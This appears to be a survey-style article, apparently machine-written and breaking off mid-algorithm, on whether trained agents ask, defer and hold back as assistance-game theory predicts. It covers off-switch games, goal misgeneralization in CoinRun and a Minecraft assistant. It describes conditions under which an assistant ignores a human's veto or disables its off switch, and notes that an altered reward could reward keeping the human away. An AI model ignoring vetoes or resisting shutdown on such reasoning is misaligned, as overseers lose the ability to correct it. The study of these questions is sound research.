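# Do trained agents and language models ask, defer and hold back as assistance games predict?

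## What assistance games predict and what would count as evidence

An assistance game is a mathematical model of one agent helping another. A human and a machine assistant act in the same environment and earn the same reward, but the reward depends on a goal that only the human knows. The assistant has to learn the goal from what the human does, says and forbids, while also trying to serve it. AI safety researchers took up the model because a machine built on it should have its own incentive to ask questions, accept correction and avoid drastic steps while it is unsure. Experimenters have looked for these behaviors in small simulated agents, in an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, and in language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary language). These experiments are informative only if the predictions are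 specific enough to be proved wrong, so this section states the predictions first.

### The game and its solution

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the formal definition on which later work builds. Their title is also the older name for an assistance game. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants from how she behaves, and in the cooperative version she can help. The game has these parts:

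- a set of states that the world can be in;
- two sets of actions, one for the human and one for the assistant;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set of possible goals, written θ;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which turns the state, the two actions and the true goal into a single number that both players earn;
- a prior, meaning a probability distribution over starting states and goals, which both players know;
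- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a starting state and a goal drawn at random from the prior. Only the human sees the goal. From then on, both players see the state of the world, choose actions, earn the reward and see what the other did. The goal can be anything that encodes what the human wants. In a coding task, for example, it could be the set of tests that the finished program has to pass (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025, *AssistanceZero*).

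The assistant's objective is always that the human gets what she wants, and watching her changes only its information about what that is. A robot that watches someone in the morning may learn that she wants coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee itself.

A full solution is a pair of policies, one per player, where a policy is a rule that maps what a player has seen to what the player does. In the best pair, the human often goes out of her way to teach the assistant. Most experiments simplify the problem by fixing the human's policy, usually by having a program stand in for her, and looking for the assistant policy that earns the most reward with it, called the best response. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that finding the best response amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which a single agent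 acts over many steps and must choose using probabilities because it cannot see everything that matters. Here the assistant cannot see the goal, so it treats each human action as a clue and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Those probabilities and the current state are all it needs from the past.

Uncertainty about its reward gives an agent a reason to ask, defer or wait only when it can expect to learn more about that reward. If it has no way to learn more, it will behave exactly as if the average of the possible rewards were the true one.

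These predictions describe optimal behavior, which nobody can compute for large games. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call exact solutions intractable in general. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a repeated version in which human and assistant both learn as they go. Over the long run, their efficient algorithms earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best pair of policies would have earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. So when a trained assistant fails to ask, the theory may still be right about the optimum, and training may have failed to reach it.

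### Asking

Suppose a request has two readings, A and B, and the assistant assigns probability 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. Doing what the human wanted is worth +10 and doing the other thing is worth −10. Acting on the more likely reading then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the assistant asks first and gets a truthful answer, it does what the human wanted and gets 10, minus a penalty for the time and annoyance of the question. Asking is better than guessing if that penalty is less than 6.

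At a confidence of 0.95, acting is worth 9, and the same question is worth asking only if it reduces the reward by less than 1. With these payoffs, the largest reduction worth accepting is always 20 times the probability that the guess is wrong. Decision theorists call this amount the value of information. The assistant asks without any bonus for questions in the reward function, because the answer would prevent a wrong act that would lower its reward.

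The value of asking also depends on the stakes and on how reliable the human's answers are. If the payoffs are three times as large, the value of asking when the assistant is 70% confident in its guess rises from 6 to 18, so an assistant should ask more readily before deleting a database than before choosing a font. If the human answers correctly 90% of the time, following her answer is worth 8, compared with 4 for the assistant's own guess, so the assistant should ask only if doing so reduces the payoff by less than 4. If she answers correctly 70% of the time, her answer is no better than the assistant's guess, and asking has no value even if it has no downside. An assistant that stops consulting her is then behaving as the theory predicts, even if it seems rude.

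An assistant can get information without asking a question. It can watch for a few steps, or begin with a part of the job that every plausible goal shares, such as digging the foundation of a house whose shape is still unclear. An experimenter who counts only questions will miss both behaviors.

### Deferring

Now suppose the assistant is considering an act that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, while doing nothing is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 2 = 7. The assistant could instead propose the act to the human, who knows its value and blocks it only if it is bad. This avoids the expected loss of 2, so deferring has an expected value of 9.

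*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes this argument with a model of when a machine would let people turn it off. The robot moves first and can act without asking the human, propose the act and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The paper proves that when the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the robot, however confident, gives some probability both to the act being good and to its being bad. The gain from waiting is the smaller of two amounts, the expected benefit from the good cases (9 in the example) and the expected harm from the bad ones (2). The human's veto is valuable because it carries information about what she wants. The robot would have no reason to allow a random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning, because it carries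 no such information.

People make mistakes, though. Let the human err at rate e in both directions, so that she blocks a good act with probability e and lets a bad one through with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e,

which beats 7 only while e is below 2/11, or about 0.18. Past that point the assistant does better for her by ignoring her. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out this kind of human, one who makes the right choice with a set probability, for any beliefs the robot might hold. They also let the error rate differ between good acts and bad ones, and the difference turns out to be large. In the example, a person who only ever errs by blocking good acts is worth deferring to while she does so less than 22% of the time. A person who only ever errs by letting bad acts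 through is worth deferring to as long as she catches any of them at all. An experiment that reports one overall figure for human error can hide which of these two people the assistant was dealing with.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used another model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In this model too, the robot's incentive to defer grows with its uncertainty and weakens as the human becomes more erratic or the expected value of the act moves further from zero. Their example is a self-driving car carrying an unaccompanied toddler, which would do badly to give the toddler an off switch.

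A robot has no incentive to defer once it is certain about the human's preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyses this case with a human who sometimes errs. Deferring then yields a weighted average of the value of acting and the value of being off. That average cannot exceed the larger of the two values, so the robot does at least as well by choosing the better option itself.

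It is tempting to conclude that designers should make assistants as doubtful as possible. That fails as well. In the simulations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the value that the robot produced was highest when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra doubt bought more deference at the price of less help. Too little doubt can do worse harm. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a robot that helps to stack blocks into one of two shapes. The human wants a shape for which the only correct next block goes at the side. The other shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. When she puts a block at the side, the robot's odds on the shape she wants double at most, because a person building the other shape would have made that move half the time. If the robot began with more than 2/3 on the wrong shape, doubling is not enough, and nothing she can do in that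 step will stop it from finishing the wrong one. The robot is uncertain, it updates on her behavior as it should by its own lights, and she still cannot correct it. (It reads her as someone simply getting on with the job. A robot that treats her moves as deliberate hints does not get stuck like this.)

The off-switch result depends on several assumptions. The human knows whether the act is good for her, even if she could not write her preferences down, and she chooses accordingly. The robot's payoff is identical to hers. There is only one decision, with no later rounds. Waiting for her does not lower the payoff. Her choice is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If it had another, it might do better to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. Finally, she knows everything relevant that the robot knows.

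*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops only the last of these. In one example, a human wants to delete some files on a computer that is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on just one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running 1.0 code on version 1.0 is worth +3, and running 2.0 code on version 2.0 is worth +5. Running 1.0 code on version 2.0 fails harmlessly, for −1, while running 2.0 code on version 1.0 crashes the machine, for −5. If the assistant always waits for approval, the best the human can do is approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs 1.0 code without asking and waits only when it has 2.0 code, the average is 1.75. The best assistant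 therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though both players are perfectly rational and want the same thing. Garber and colleagues also show that, counterintuitively, giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the best assistant defer less often.

A machine that ignores a person's veto may be a bad assistant, may know something the person does not, or may have good reason to think the person is unreliable. In experiments where language models face being shut down, an observer cannot always tell which explanation applies.

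### Waiting

Caution sounds like a matter of temperament. Much of it follows from arithmetic about information that has yet to arrive.

Suppose the same act, worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, cannot be undone. No human is available to approve it, but after one step the assistant will learn whether the act is good or bad. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. Waiting lets the assistant act only in the good case, which is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.55, while acting now is worth 7. It should therefore wait, and should do so even if the answer takes up to four steps, but not five. The assistant prefers to wait because it maximizes expected value, not because it is averse to risk.

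Economists have studied this effect in decisions about wilderness and dams. The OECD traces the idea to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry, and defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility, and a chance to learn more. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) examines how it relates to the option value that Dixit and Pindyck described for business investments, where an investor who cannot recover her money may gain by waiting until the returns are clearer.

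Irreversibility matters as much as the other two. If the assistant could act now and repair a bad outcome completely at the next step, acting would be worth 9 and waiting would only waste time. With partial repair, waiting is better only if the loss left after a bad act is more than 4.5. An assistant that hesitates equally before reversible and irreversible steps is therefore not following this logic.

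*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) puts the same structure into an assistance game. In its "delayed specification" games, the agent learns the true reward function after some time and cannot learn anything about it before then. Until that point, a good policy balances expected immediate reward against the agent's ability to pursue whichever goal turns out to be correct. An agent following such a policy keeps its options open, so it avoids actions that would be ruinous under goals it has not yet ruled out.

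Risk aversion is a separate reason to hold back, and the theory does not include it. If the agent in the example cannot learn anything more, it must choose between an average reward of 7 for acting and a certain 0 for not acting. An agent that maximizes expected reward acts, despite a one-in-ten chance of doing harm worth 20. A risk-averse agent might refuse, giving up some average reward to avoid the chance of harm. People may well want their assistants to be risk-averse, particularly when the harm falls on somebody else, but a designer has to build that in as an extra assumption. An experiment could test for this by telling the agent that no further information is coming and checking whether it still holds back. If it does, the value of waiting for information cannot be the reason.

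### What an experiment has to show

Studies in this literature most often report a rate, such as the share of conversations in which a model asks at least one clarifying question. A rate alone is weak evidence, because assistants that ask about different requests can have the same rate. Suppose an assistant is 0.7 sure of half the requests in a batch and 0.95 sure of the other half, with payoffs of ±10 as before, and asking lowers the payoff by 3. It should ask about every unclear request and none of the clear ones, for an ask rate of 50% and an average payoff of 8. An assistant that asks at random half the time has the same ask rate but averages 6.75, which is worse than asking every time (7). One that asks only about the clear requests also has an ask rate of 50%, and averages 5.5.

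The theory predicts how behavior should shift when the situation changes. In the table below, the predictions about questions start from the request with two readings and a confidence of 0.7, and the predictions about deference start from the act that is good with probability 0.9.

| Situation | Highest cost at which asking pays | Highest human error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 18% |
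| More confidence (0.95 in the reading, 0.99 in the act) | 1 | 2% |
| All gains and losses three times as large | 18 | 18% |
| Consulting the human costs 1 | 6, so the assistant still asks | 9% |
| The human is right 90% of the time | 4 | 18%, so the assistant still defers |

In the third row, higher stakes should make an assistant ask more, because a mistake does more harm while the burden of a question stays the same. They should not make it defer more if deferring carries no penalty and gains and losses grow in proportion. Researchers testing the effect of higher stakes therefore have to specify which payoffs they raised.

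The theory's predictions depend on how unsure the assistant is, but experimenters control how ambiguous the request is, and an ambiguous request doesn't always make the assistant unsure. A language model that reads a vague request, settles on one meaning with great confidence and acts on it may be choosing perfectly well given a bad belief. Improving that model would require better-calibrated probabilities, not better decision-making. Experimenters can distinguish these two faults if they measure the model's confidence separately, but not if they measure only whether it asked.

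Every experiment raises three questions. The first is whether the behavior appeared at all. This is the easiest to answer but provides the weakest evidence, because a model can learn to ask questions from polite text in its training data without learning to use the answers. A "no" can also mislead. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training models to give responses people rate highly, rewards single replies and so discourages clarifying questions. If a model trained this way rarely asks, we learn something about its training but very little about how a good solution to an assistance game would behave.

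The main test is whether the behavior varies as predicted. The experimenter has to change the uncertainty, the stakes, the burden of asking or the reliability of the human, preferably one at a time, and measure how often the agent asks, defers or holds back. Habit, unlike a response to the value of information, produces a rate that stays flat or follows surface features such as the length of the request.

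Evidence should also show whether the behavior lasts in held-out conditions, meaning tasks, people, tools or prompts that differ from those in training. The theory gives reason to doubt that it will, because a best response is a best response to one particular human policy. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates humans who choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs they are still learning. Assistants trained with a correct model of this learning improved the results of all four suboptimal learning strategies tested. Assistants that assumed the human already knew the best option and only slipped occasionally could leave her worse off than no assistant at all. An assistant can therefore ask, defer and wait as it should with the simulated person it trained on, and still go wrong with a real person who behaves differently.

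## Early reinforcement learning agents in small simulated worlds

Researchers tested whether agents would ask and wait in grids a few squares wide and in simple video games before anyone trained an assistant in a world as large as Minecraft. There were only a few possible goals, often just two, so a neural network could learn by trial and error what to do while it did not know which one applied. These agents are tiny by current standards, but they remain useful because the experimenters knew exactly which uncertainties the training included and which it left out.

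### Assistants that learned to follow and to ask

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained an assistant from scratch beside a second agent that played the role of the human. They shared a five-by-five grid containing ten objects of two kinds, and had ten time steps to collect the right kind. Each object of the right kind gave both agents a reward of +1, and each of the wrong kind gave both −1. Only the partner knew which kind was right, and it could not send messages. At each step, an agent could move in one of four directions or stay put. This setup is close to the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, except that neither agent has direct access to the other's actions and, in some versions, each sees only part of the grid.

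Both agents used Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward of each available action and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate. The assistant's network had a memory that lasted for one game. The experimenters withheld rewards until the game was over, so the assistant had to work out the goal from the partner's movements rather than by picking something up and checking the score.

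In the first experiment, both agents saw the whole grid. Woodward and colleagues ran two versions, one with no penalty for movement and one with a penalty of 0.4 for each step the partner took. They trained ten pairs of agents in each version and tested them on 100 layouts not used in training.

| Average joint reward | Partner moves freely | Each partner step costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Partner alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
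| With an assistant that has no memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| With the full assistant | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| With an assistant that knows the goal | 4.9 | 4.0 |

The assistant's own pickups earned 1.3 of the 4.6 points when the partner's steps carried no penalty, and 3.2 of the 3.6 points when they carried a large penalty. With the large penalty, the partner made one or two moves that hinted at which kind of object to collect and left the rest to the assistant, which learned to treat even the partner's standing still as a clue. The assistant without memory moved in 80% of the steps in the no-penalty version and never collected anything. Collecting nothing is sensible for an agent that cannot accumulate evidence, because a blind pickup is worth nothing on average if both kinds are equally likely to be the right one.

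In the first experiment, the assistant only had to watch. In the second, Woodward and colleagues limited each agent's view to the adjacent squares and put all the objects around the edge of the grid, so an assistant that wandered off could not see what its partner was doing. The trained assistants moved along with the partner until its actions revealed the goal, then left and collected objects on their own. The pairs averaged 4.7 points, with 1.9 from the assistant.

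In an even smaller world, a short L-shaped corridor with one object, the assistant learned to ask something like a question. The experimenters showed the assistant the goal in half of the games and imposed a penalty of 0.1 for each step the partner took, so the partner had a reason not to volunteer information that the assistant might already have. An assistant that did not know the goal stepped into the partner's field of view. The partner then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step toward it only if the object was worth collecting. Nobody had programmed this convention; the two agents learned it because it raised their shared reward.

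Woodward and colleagues identified these behaviors by tracing the agents' paths and splitting the reward according to which agent had collected what. This is reasonable evidence, but it leaves some doubt. An assistant might stay near its partner because both are heading for the edge, where the objects are. Its departure right after a revealing move counts against this explanation, but a better test would show the same assistant the goal at the start and see whether it still stayed near its partner. The assistant did know the goal in half of the corridor games, but the printed traces cover only the other half. There were only eight possible corridor games, and the agents had trained on all of them.

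The assistants that followed their partners and the ones that watched from a distance were also different networks, trained in different worlds. The difference in their behavior therefore shows that training adapts an assistant to the information it will lack, but not that a single assistant would seek more information in games where it knew less. Only the corridor experiment varied the assistant's knowledge from one game to the next.

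In the last experiment, people replaced the artificial partners. The assistant now saw a small image of its surroundings, and the objects were lemons and plums. Training collapsed in 64% of runs even with the more stable of two network designs. Ten participants who were unfamiliar with the research each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without. They averaged 4.2 points with it and 3.8 alone, a significant difference. The same assistants scored 4.6 with the artificial partners they had trained with.

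Nearly all of that gap came from the 12% of games with people in which the assistant misread the goal and collected only the wrong fruit. Without those games, the average was 4.7, statistically the same as with the artificial partner. Judging from the rounded averages, the misread games averaged roughly half a point, so the person would have done far better alone. The ten-step games left little time to correct the assistant, and the person could not veto its actions.

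Woodward and colleagues attributed the misreadings to co-adaptation, meaning that each pair had developed habits that worked only within that pair. In the experiment with the narrow view, for example, a pair tended to take its first step in the same direction in every game, but the direction differed between training runs. An assistant was also limited to learning from the kinds of signal that had emerged in training. The researchers suggested training each assistant with a population of partners to address these problems.

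Laidlaw and colleagues count about ten or fewer reward parameters in this and other earlier assistance games, and they built their Minecraft assistant for a vastly larger set. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) drops goal inference and trains an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, a measure of how much her actions can affect what happens next. In one test, the assistant moves blocks on a grid while a simulated human tries to reach a target. On the easiest version, the new method eventually did about as well as an earlier empowerment method, though it learned more slowly. Such an assistant keeps no estimate of the person's goal, so it has no reason to ask about it.

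### Kitchens in which the person is away

Woodward's assistants could watch their partner from the first step, whereas Shah and colleagues, in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), considered what an assistant should do while the person is out of the room. In their main example, the assistant has to bake a pie without knowing whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. Every pie needs the same dough, so the assistant makes that first, asks about the filling when she returns, and then finishes the pie. If she will return too late for that, it bakes the pie she is most likely to want.

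Some invented numbers show why this plan is best. Suppose the right pie is worth 10, any other pie is worth 4, and apple has a 0.5 probability of being right. A phone call while she is out lowers the total by 4, and a question once she is back lowers it by 0.5.

1. The assistant makes the dough, which is useful whatever she wants and commits it to nothing.
2. It could now add apple, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. It could phone her, which is worth 10 − 4 = 6. Or it could leave the dough on the counter until she returns and then ask, which is worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. It waits.
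3. She comes back and answers, and the assistant adds the filling she named and bakes the pie.

If she is due back after it is too late to add a filling, the third option in step 2 is no longer available. Guessing is then better than phoning, so the assistant bakes an apple pie without asking.

Shah and colleagues compared this with reward learning, in which an agent first gathers feedback, settles on an estimate of what the person wants, and only then acts. Such an agent has to choose at the outset between phoning her and guessing. With the numbers above, it guesses, and scores 2.5 points less than the assistant. It cannot make the dough in the meantime, because it must finish learning before it acts.

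In a second kitchen, the person wants an apple pie, but some of the apples may have worms, and the assistant does not know whether she would want those in the compost or the trash. It asks only if it finds worms, because the answer matters only then. Suppose there are worms one time in five, each bin is equally likely to be the right one, using the wrong bin lowers the reward by 4, and asking lowers it by 1. Before the assistant has looked at the apples, an answer would raise the reward by 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.4 on average, which is less than the penalty for asking. After it has found worms, an answer would raise the reward by 2 on average. An agent that has to ask all its questions in advance should therefore not ask this one, and will sometimes use the wrong bin. In a third kitchen, the assistant cannot ask questions, so it has to infer from the person's physical actions whether she would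 prefer cake or pie.

These examples show a single assistant changing its behavior with the situation. Woodward and colleagues trained their agents separately, so those agents mostly could not show this. But the kitchens contain only a handful of ingredients, and the person follows a script that fits the assistant's assumptions about her. The examples show how an assistant can help well when its model of the person is correct, and give little reason to expect the same from an agent trained in a larger world.

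*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) tested an assistant that advises a decision-maker instead of taking over. In simulation, the assistant did significantly better than methods that first elicit the reward function and then automate the task. An assistant that inferred and allowed for the decision-maker's biases also did better than one that did not.

### Agents that asked after the mistake

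In both the grids and the kitchens, the designers built uncertainty into the game. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied an agent whose training gave it nothing to be unsure about. It played CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, so learning to run to the right-hand end scored as well as learning to get the coin. When the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent jumped over it and kept going to the wall. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that the agent stays competent but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

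This experiment was not quite an assistance game. The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, and it chose the first agent's next move whenever that agent asked for help. The first agent also had not learned when to ask. After it was trained, Trinh and colleagues added a rule that made it ask whenever a signal from inside its network crossed a threshold.

They tested five measures of the agent's uncertainty about its next move, including the probability of its most probable move and the entropy of its move probabilities, which is high when they are spread evenly. They set the thresholds for asking from the training levels. With a 20th percentile threshold, the agent asks for help when the probability of its most probable move is lower than it was in 80% of training steps. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. Asking for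 help carried no penalty, so they compared methods at equal rates of asking, over 1,000 levels.

Help raised the score with all five signals, even when the agent asked very rarely. But the agent made most of its requests at the far right wall, where the coin used to be, and by then it had usually run past the coin. It seldom asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was the only thing that had changed.

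The signals measured uncertainty about the next move. An agent that has learned to run right has no such uncertainty when it passes a coin, only when running right stops working. The training levels fit two possible goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. A careful observer would have considered both and seen at once that the new levels distinguish between them, but the network showed no sign of representing both.

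Trinh and colleagues next tried to detect the unfamiliar scene directly. They used Deep SVDD, a method that fits a tight sphere around training examples and scores new examples by their distance from its center. The method barely improved on the first five signals when applied to the raw image. It did clearly better with the agent's internal features, but its requests showed no connection with the appearance of the coin.

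They then compared these methods with an agent that asked at random, with a fixed probability at each step. At the same ask rate, random asking was significantly better than all five measures of indecision. It was about as good as the anomaly detector. This is probably because random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the mistake.

Trinh and colleagues tested how much better the timing could be by training two controllers on the test levels, which a real deployment would not allow. Each controller decided at every step whether to use the agent's move or the mentor's. Both far outscored every other method. The one that received the raw image used the mentor's move 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal features used the mentor's move 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4%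 with it absent. It had learned to use the mentor's move near ledges, where coins often appeared in the test levels.

Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, because a controller may fail to use information that is present but hard to extract. Either way, a rule that uses only those features was unlikely to detect that the coin had moved.

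A broader follow-up suggests that the problem is not limited to CoinRun. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and tasks for a robot arm. At each step, a novice agent chooses whether to act itself or let an expert act. It trains without the expert. Each step the expert takes reduces the total reward by a fraction α of the average reward per step, so at α = 1 an agent that always lets the expert act earns about zero. Danesh and colleagues scored each method over a range of values of α, so that no method could do well just by always asking for help.

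No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Random asking, with the probability tuned in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. The ranking also differed from the one in the CoinRun study, with signals based on the novice's action probabilities significantly outperforming Deep SVDD in 10 environments.

Danesh and colleagues also looked for the cause of the shortfall. With no expert available in training, they chose each method's threshold by rehearsing on the training tasks, with a weakened novice in the novice's role and the real novice in the expert's. Choosing the threshold under the true test conditions made little difference in most environments, though CoinRun was an exception. Replacing the asking rule with a network trained on the test environments brought large gains in 10 of the 19. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the rules, which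 compare one number with a threshold and are too simple to pick out the right moments to ask. Among the networks trained on the test environments, those that saw the raw observations did better in 15 of the 19 than those given only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. This fits what Trinh and colleagues found with the coin.

In theory, asking for help can do much more. In *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) study agents that can make irreparable errors. They prove that, in their setting, any algorithm that avoids catastrophe by asking for help also has sublinear regret, meaning its average loss per step shrinks toward zero. Avoiding catastrophe this way requires asking before the error, and the CoinRun agent mostly asked afterward.

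### Uncertainty that training included and uncertainty it left out

The fruit-collecting assistants sought information at the right time and the CoinRun agent did not. Two differences could explain this. Woodward and colleagues trained the information-seeking itself, while Trinh and colleagues attached a rule for asking to an agent that had already finished training. In every training run, the assistants had also faced uncertainty about which objects counted, while the CoinRun agent had never seen a coin out of place.

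The second difference matters even when no one can ask for help. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with more variety in training. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected them anywhere in the level. A little variation was enough for it to learn to reach the coin rather than the end. The results for the controllers trained on the test levels are consistent with this, since the one that could see the coin learned to ask for help when the coin appeared.

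This remedy requires the designer to know in advance what will vary. A designer who thinks to move the coin during training has little need for a mentor to handle moved coins. A mentor is useful mainly for changes that nobody anticipated, and those are also the cases in which signals from inside the agent performed worst.

The test with human players was a milder case of the same problem. The assistants had trained with uncertainty about which fruit to collect, but each had trained with only one artificial partner, so it had never needed to be uncertain about what a partner's movements meant. Playing with people required that uncertainty, and in about one game in eight the assistant kept collecting the wrong fruit until the end.

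## Training a house-building assistant in Minecraft

An assistant that has to choose between lemons and plums can practice with every possible goal, but one that helps build a house can't, because the human could want any of more than 10^400 houses. Laidlaw and colleagues created a game with that many goals, the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, to find out whether deep reinforcement learning can still produce a useful assistant. A widely used algorithm failed, so they wrote a new one, AssistanceZero, which did much better. They also needed a simulated human for the assistant to train with, but the obvious methods produced programs that did not behave much like people.

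### The game

The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. At each step, a player can do nothing, move one location in any of six directions, break a block or place one. Placing a block means choosing a location and a type, so there are over 20,000 possible actions, though only a small share are valid at any moment. Both players have unlimited blocks, which makes the assistant's job harder because it cannot help by fetching materials when it knows nothing about the house.

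The human can see the goal house, but the assistant cannot. The houses come from the data behind Facebook AI's *CraftAssist, a platform for collaborative AI bots in Minecraft*, a project that recorded people building whatever house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger houses to fit the grid and tested the assistant on houses it had not trained on. The training houses are a tiny fraction of the 10^400 possible goals, but they share features such as walls and roofs, so an assistant can infer a lot from a few blocks. It needs hardly any knowledge of the goal to dig a foundation, but a great deal to add the final decorations.

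The reward depends on the edit distance, the smallest number of place and break actions needed to turn the current blocks into the goal house. At each step, both players get the amount by which their actions reduced this distance. A correct block action by either player therefore gives both +1, and a wrong one gives both −1.

This rule limits which of the theory's predictions the game can test. If a block has probability p of being right, placing it has an expected immediate reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when the assistant is more than 50% confident. But either player can break a wrong block and regain the lost point. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Laidlaw and colleagues used in training, a wrong block that someone breaks ten steps later lowers the total reward by 1 − 0.95^10, or about 0.4, plus the reward for whatever the players could have built in the meantime.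 The assistant therefore has some reason to hold back while it is unsure, but it never faces the irreversible harm that makes caution most valuable.

The players also cannot talk, so the assistant can seek information only by watching, waiting, or perhaps placing a block to see whether the human removes it. The human can correct the assistant only by undoing its work.

### Why PPO learned to build almost nothing

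Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that makes a network more likely to choose actions that were followed by high total reward. PPO is model-free, meaning it does not learn to predict what will happen next and so cannot plan ahead. In each training game, the assistant worked beside a simulated human that imitated recorded players. In 1,000 test games with the same simulated human and new houses, the assistant did not help at all.

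When PPO trained an agent that could see the goal, the agent working alone completed an average of 96% of a house in five minutes. PPO had difficulty when the agent had to work out the goal and act on it at the same time, using a very noisy reward. Suppose the assistant places a block that it has a 60% chance of getting right. The action is worth +0.2 on average, but in any one game it yields either +1 or −1. In the same step, the human may also gain or lose a point for reasons unrelated to the assistant, and the same happens at every later step. PPO has to detect the action's small average benefit in the sum of all these rewards.

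Early in training, most of the assistant's block actions are wrong, so it learns from the rewards to leave the blocks alone and settles into building little or nothing. This is not caution, because a cautious assistant should start to build once the human's walls have made the intended house clear, and this one still contributed nothing over the course of a game.

The table below shows how much each version helped. The changes to PPO accumulate from row to row.

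| Assistant | House completed | Simulated human's block actions | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Reward only for the assistant's own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Extra training signal for correct block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during testing | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

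Laidlaw and colleagues published results for 21 combinations of PPO settings. The best assistant built 7.2% of the house, and the worst did damage equal to 14.4% of it. They also trained the PPO network to predict the goal as a side task, which should have helped if the network's only problem was failing to identify the human's goal. Adding this task to the best version reduced the assistant's share from 7.2% to 2.8%. A network can evidently learn to predict the goal without learning to use the prediction to choose actions.

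Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions reduced the noise, but it also changed the assistant's objective. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous. Under the shared reward, a correct block earns +1 whoever places it. Under the altered reward, the assistant earns nothing for a block the human places, so it could raise its score by keeping her away from the house and placing the block itself. Laidlaw and colleagues do not report that an assistant did this. They used the altered reward because, without it, their PPO assistants either just moved around and waited or placed and broke the same block repeatedly.

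### How AssistanceZero plans without knowing the goal

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. Tree search simulates possible sequences of moves before choosing a move. This requires the situation each move leads to and the reward it brings. For an assistant, both are unknown, because the next situation also depends on what the human does and the reward depends on the hidden goal, so AssistanceZero learns to predict them.

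Its network takes in everything that has happened in the game so far and has four outputs, which machine learning researchers call heads:

- the policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- the value head estimates the total discounted reward still to come;
- the goal head gives, for every location, the probability that each type of block belongs there;
- the human action head gives a probability for each action the human might take next.

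The search then builds a tree of possible futures, adding one new situation in each simulation.

1. Starting from the present, the program chooses an assistant action to try. It picks the one with the highest value of Q + c × π × √N / (1 + n). Here Q is the action's average result so far, π is its probability from the policy head, N is the number of tries for all actions in this situation, n is the number for this one, and c is a constant. The formula favors actions that have worked well, look promising or have had few tries.
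2. The program draws a human action at random from the probabilities in the human action head.
3. It works out how the two actions change the grid and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals, weighted by their predicted probabilities.
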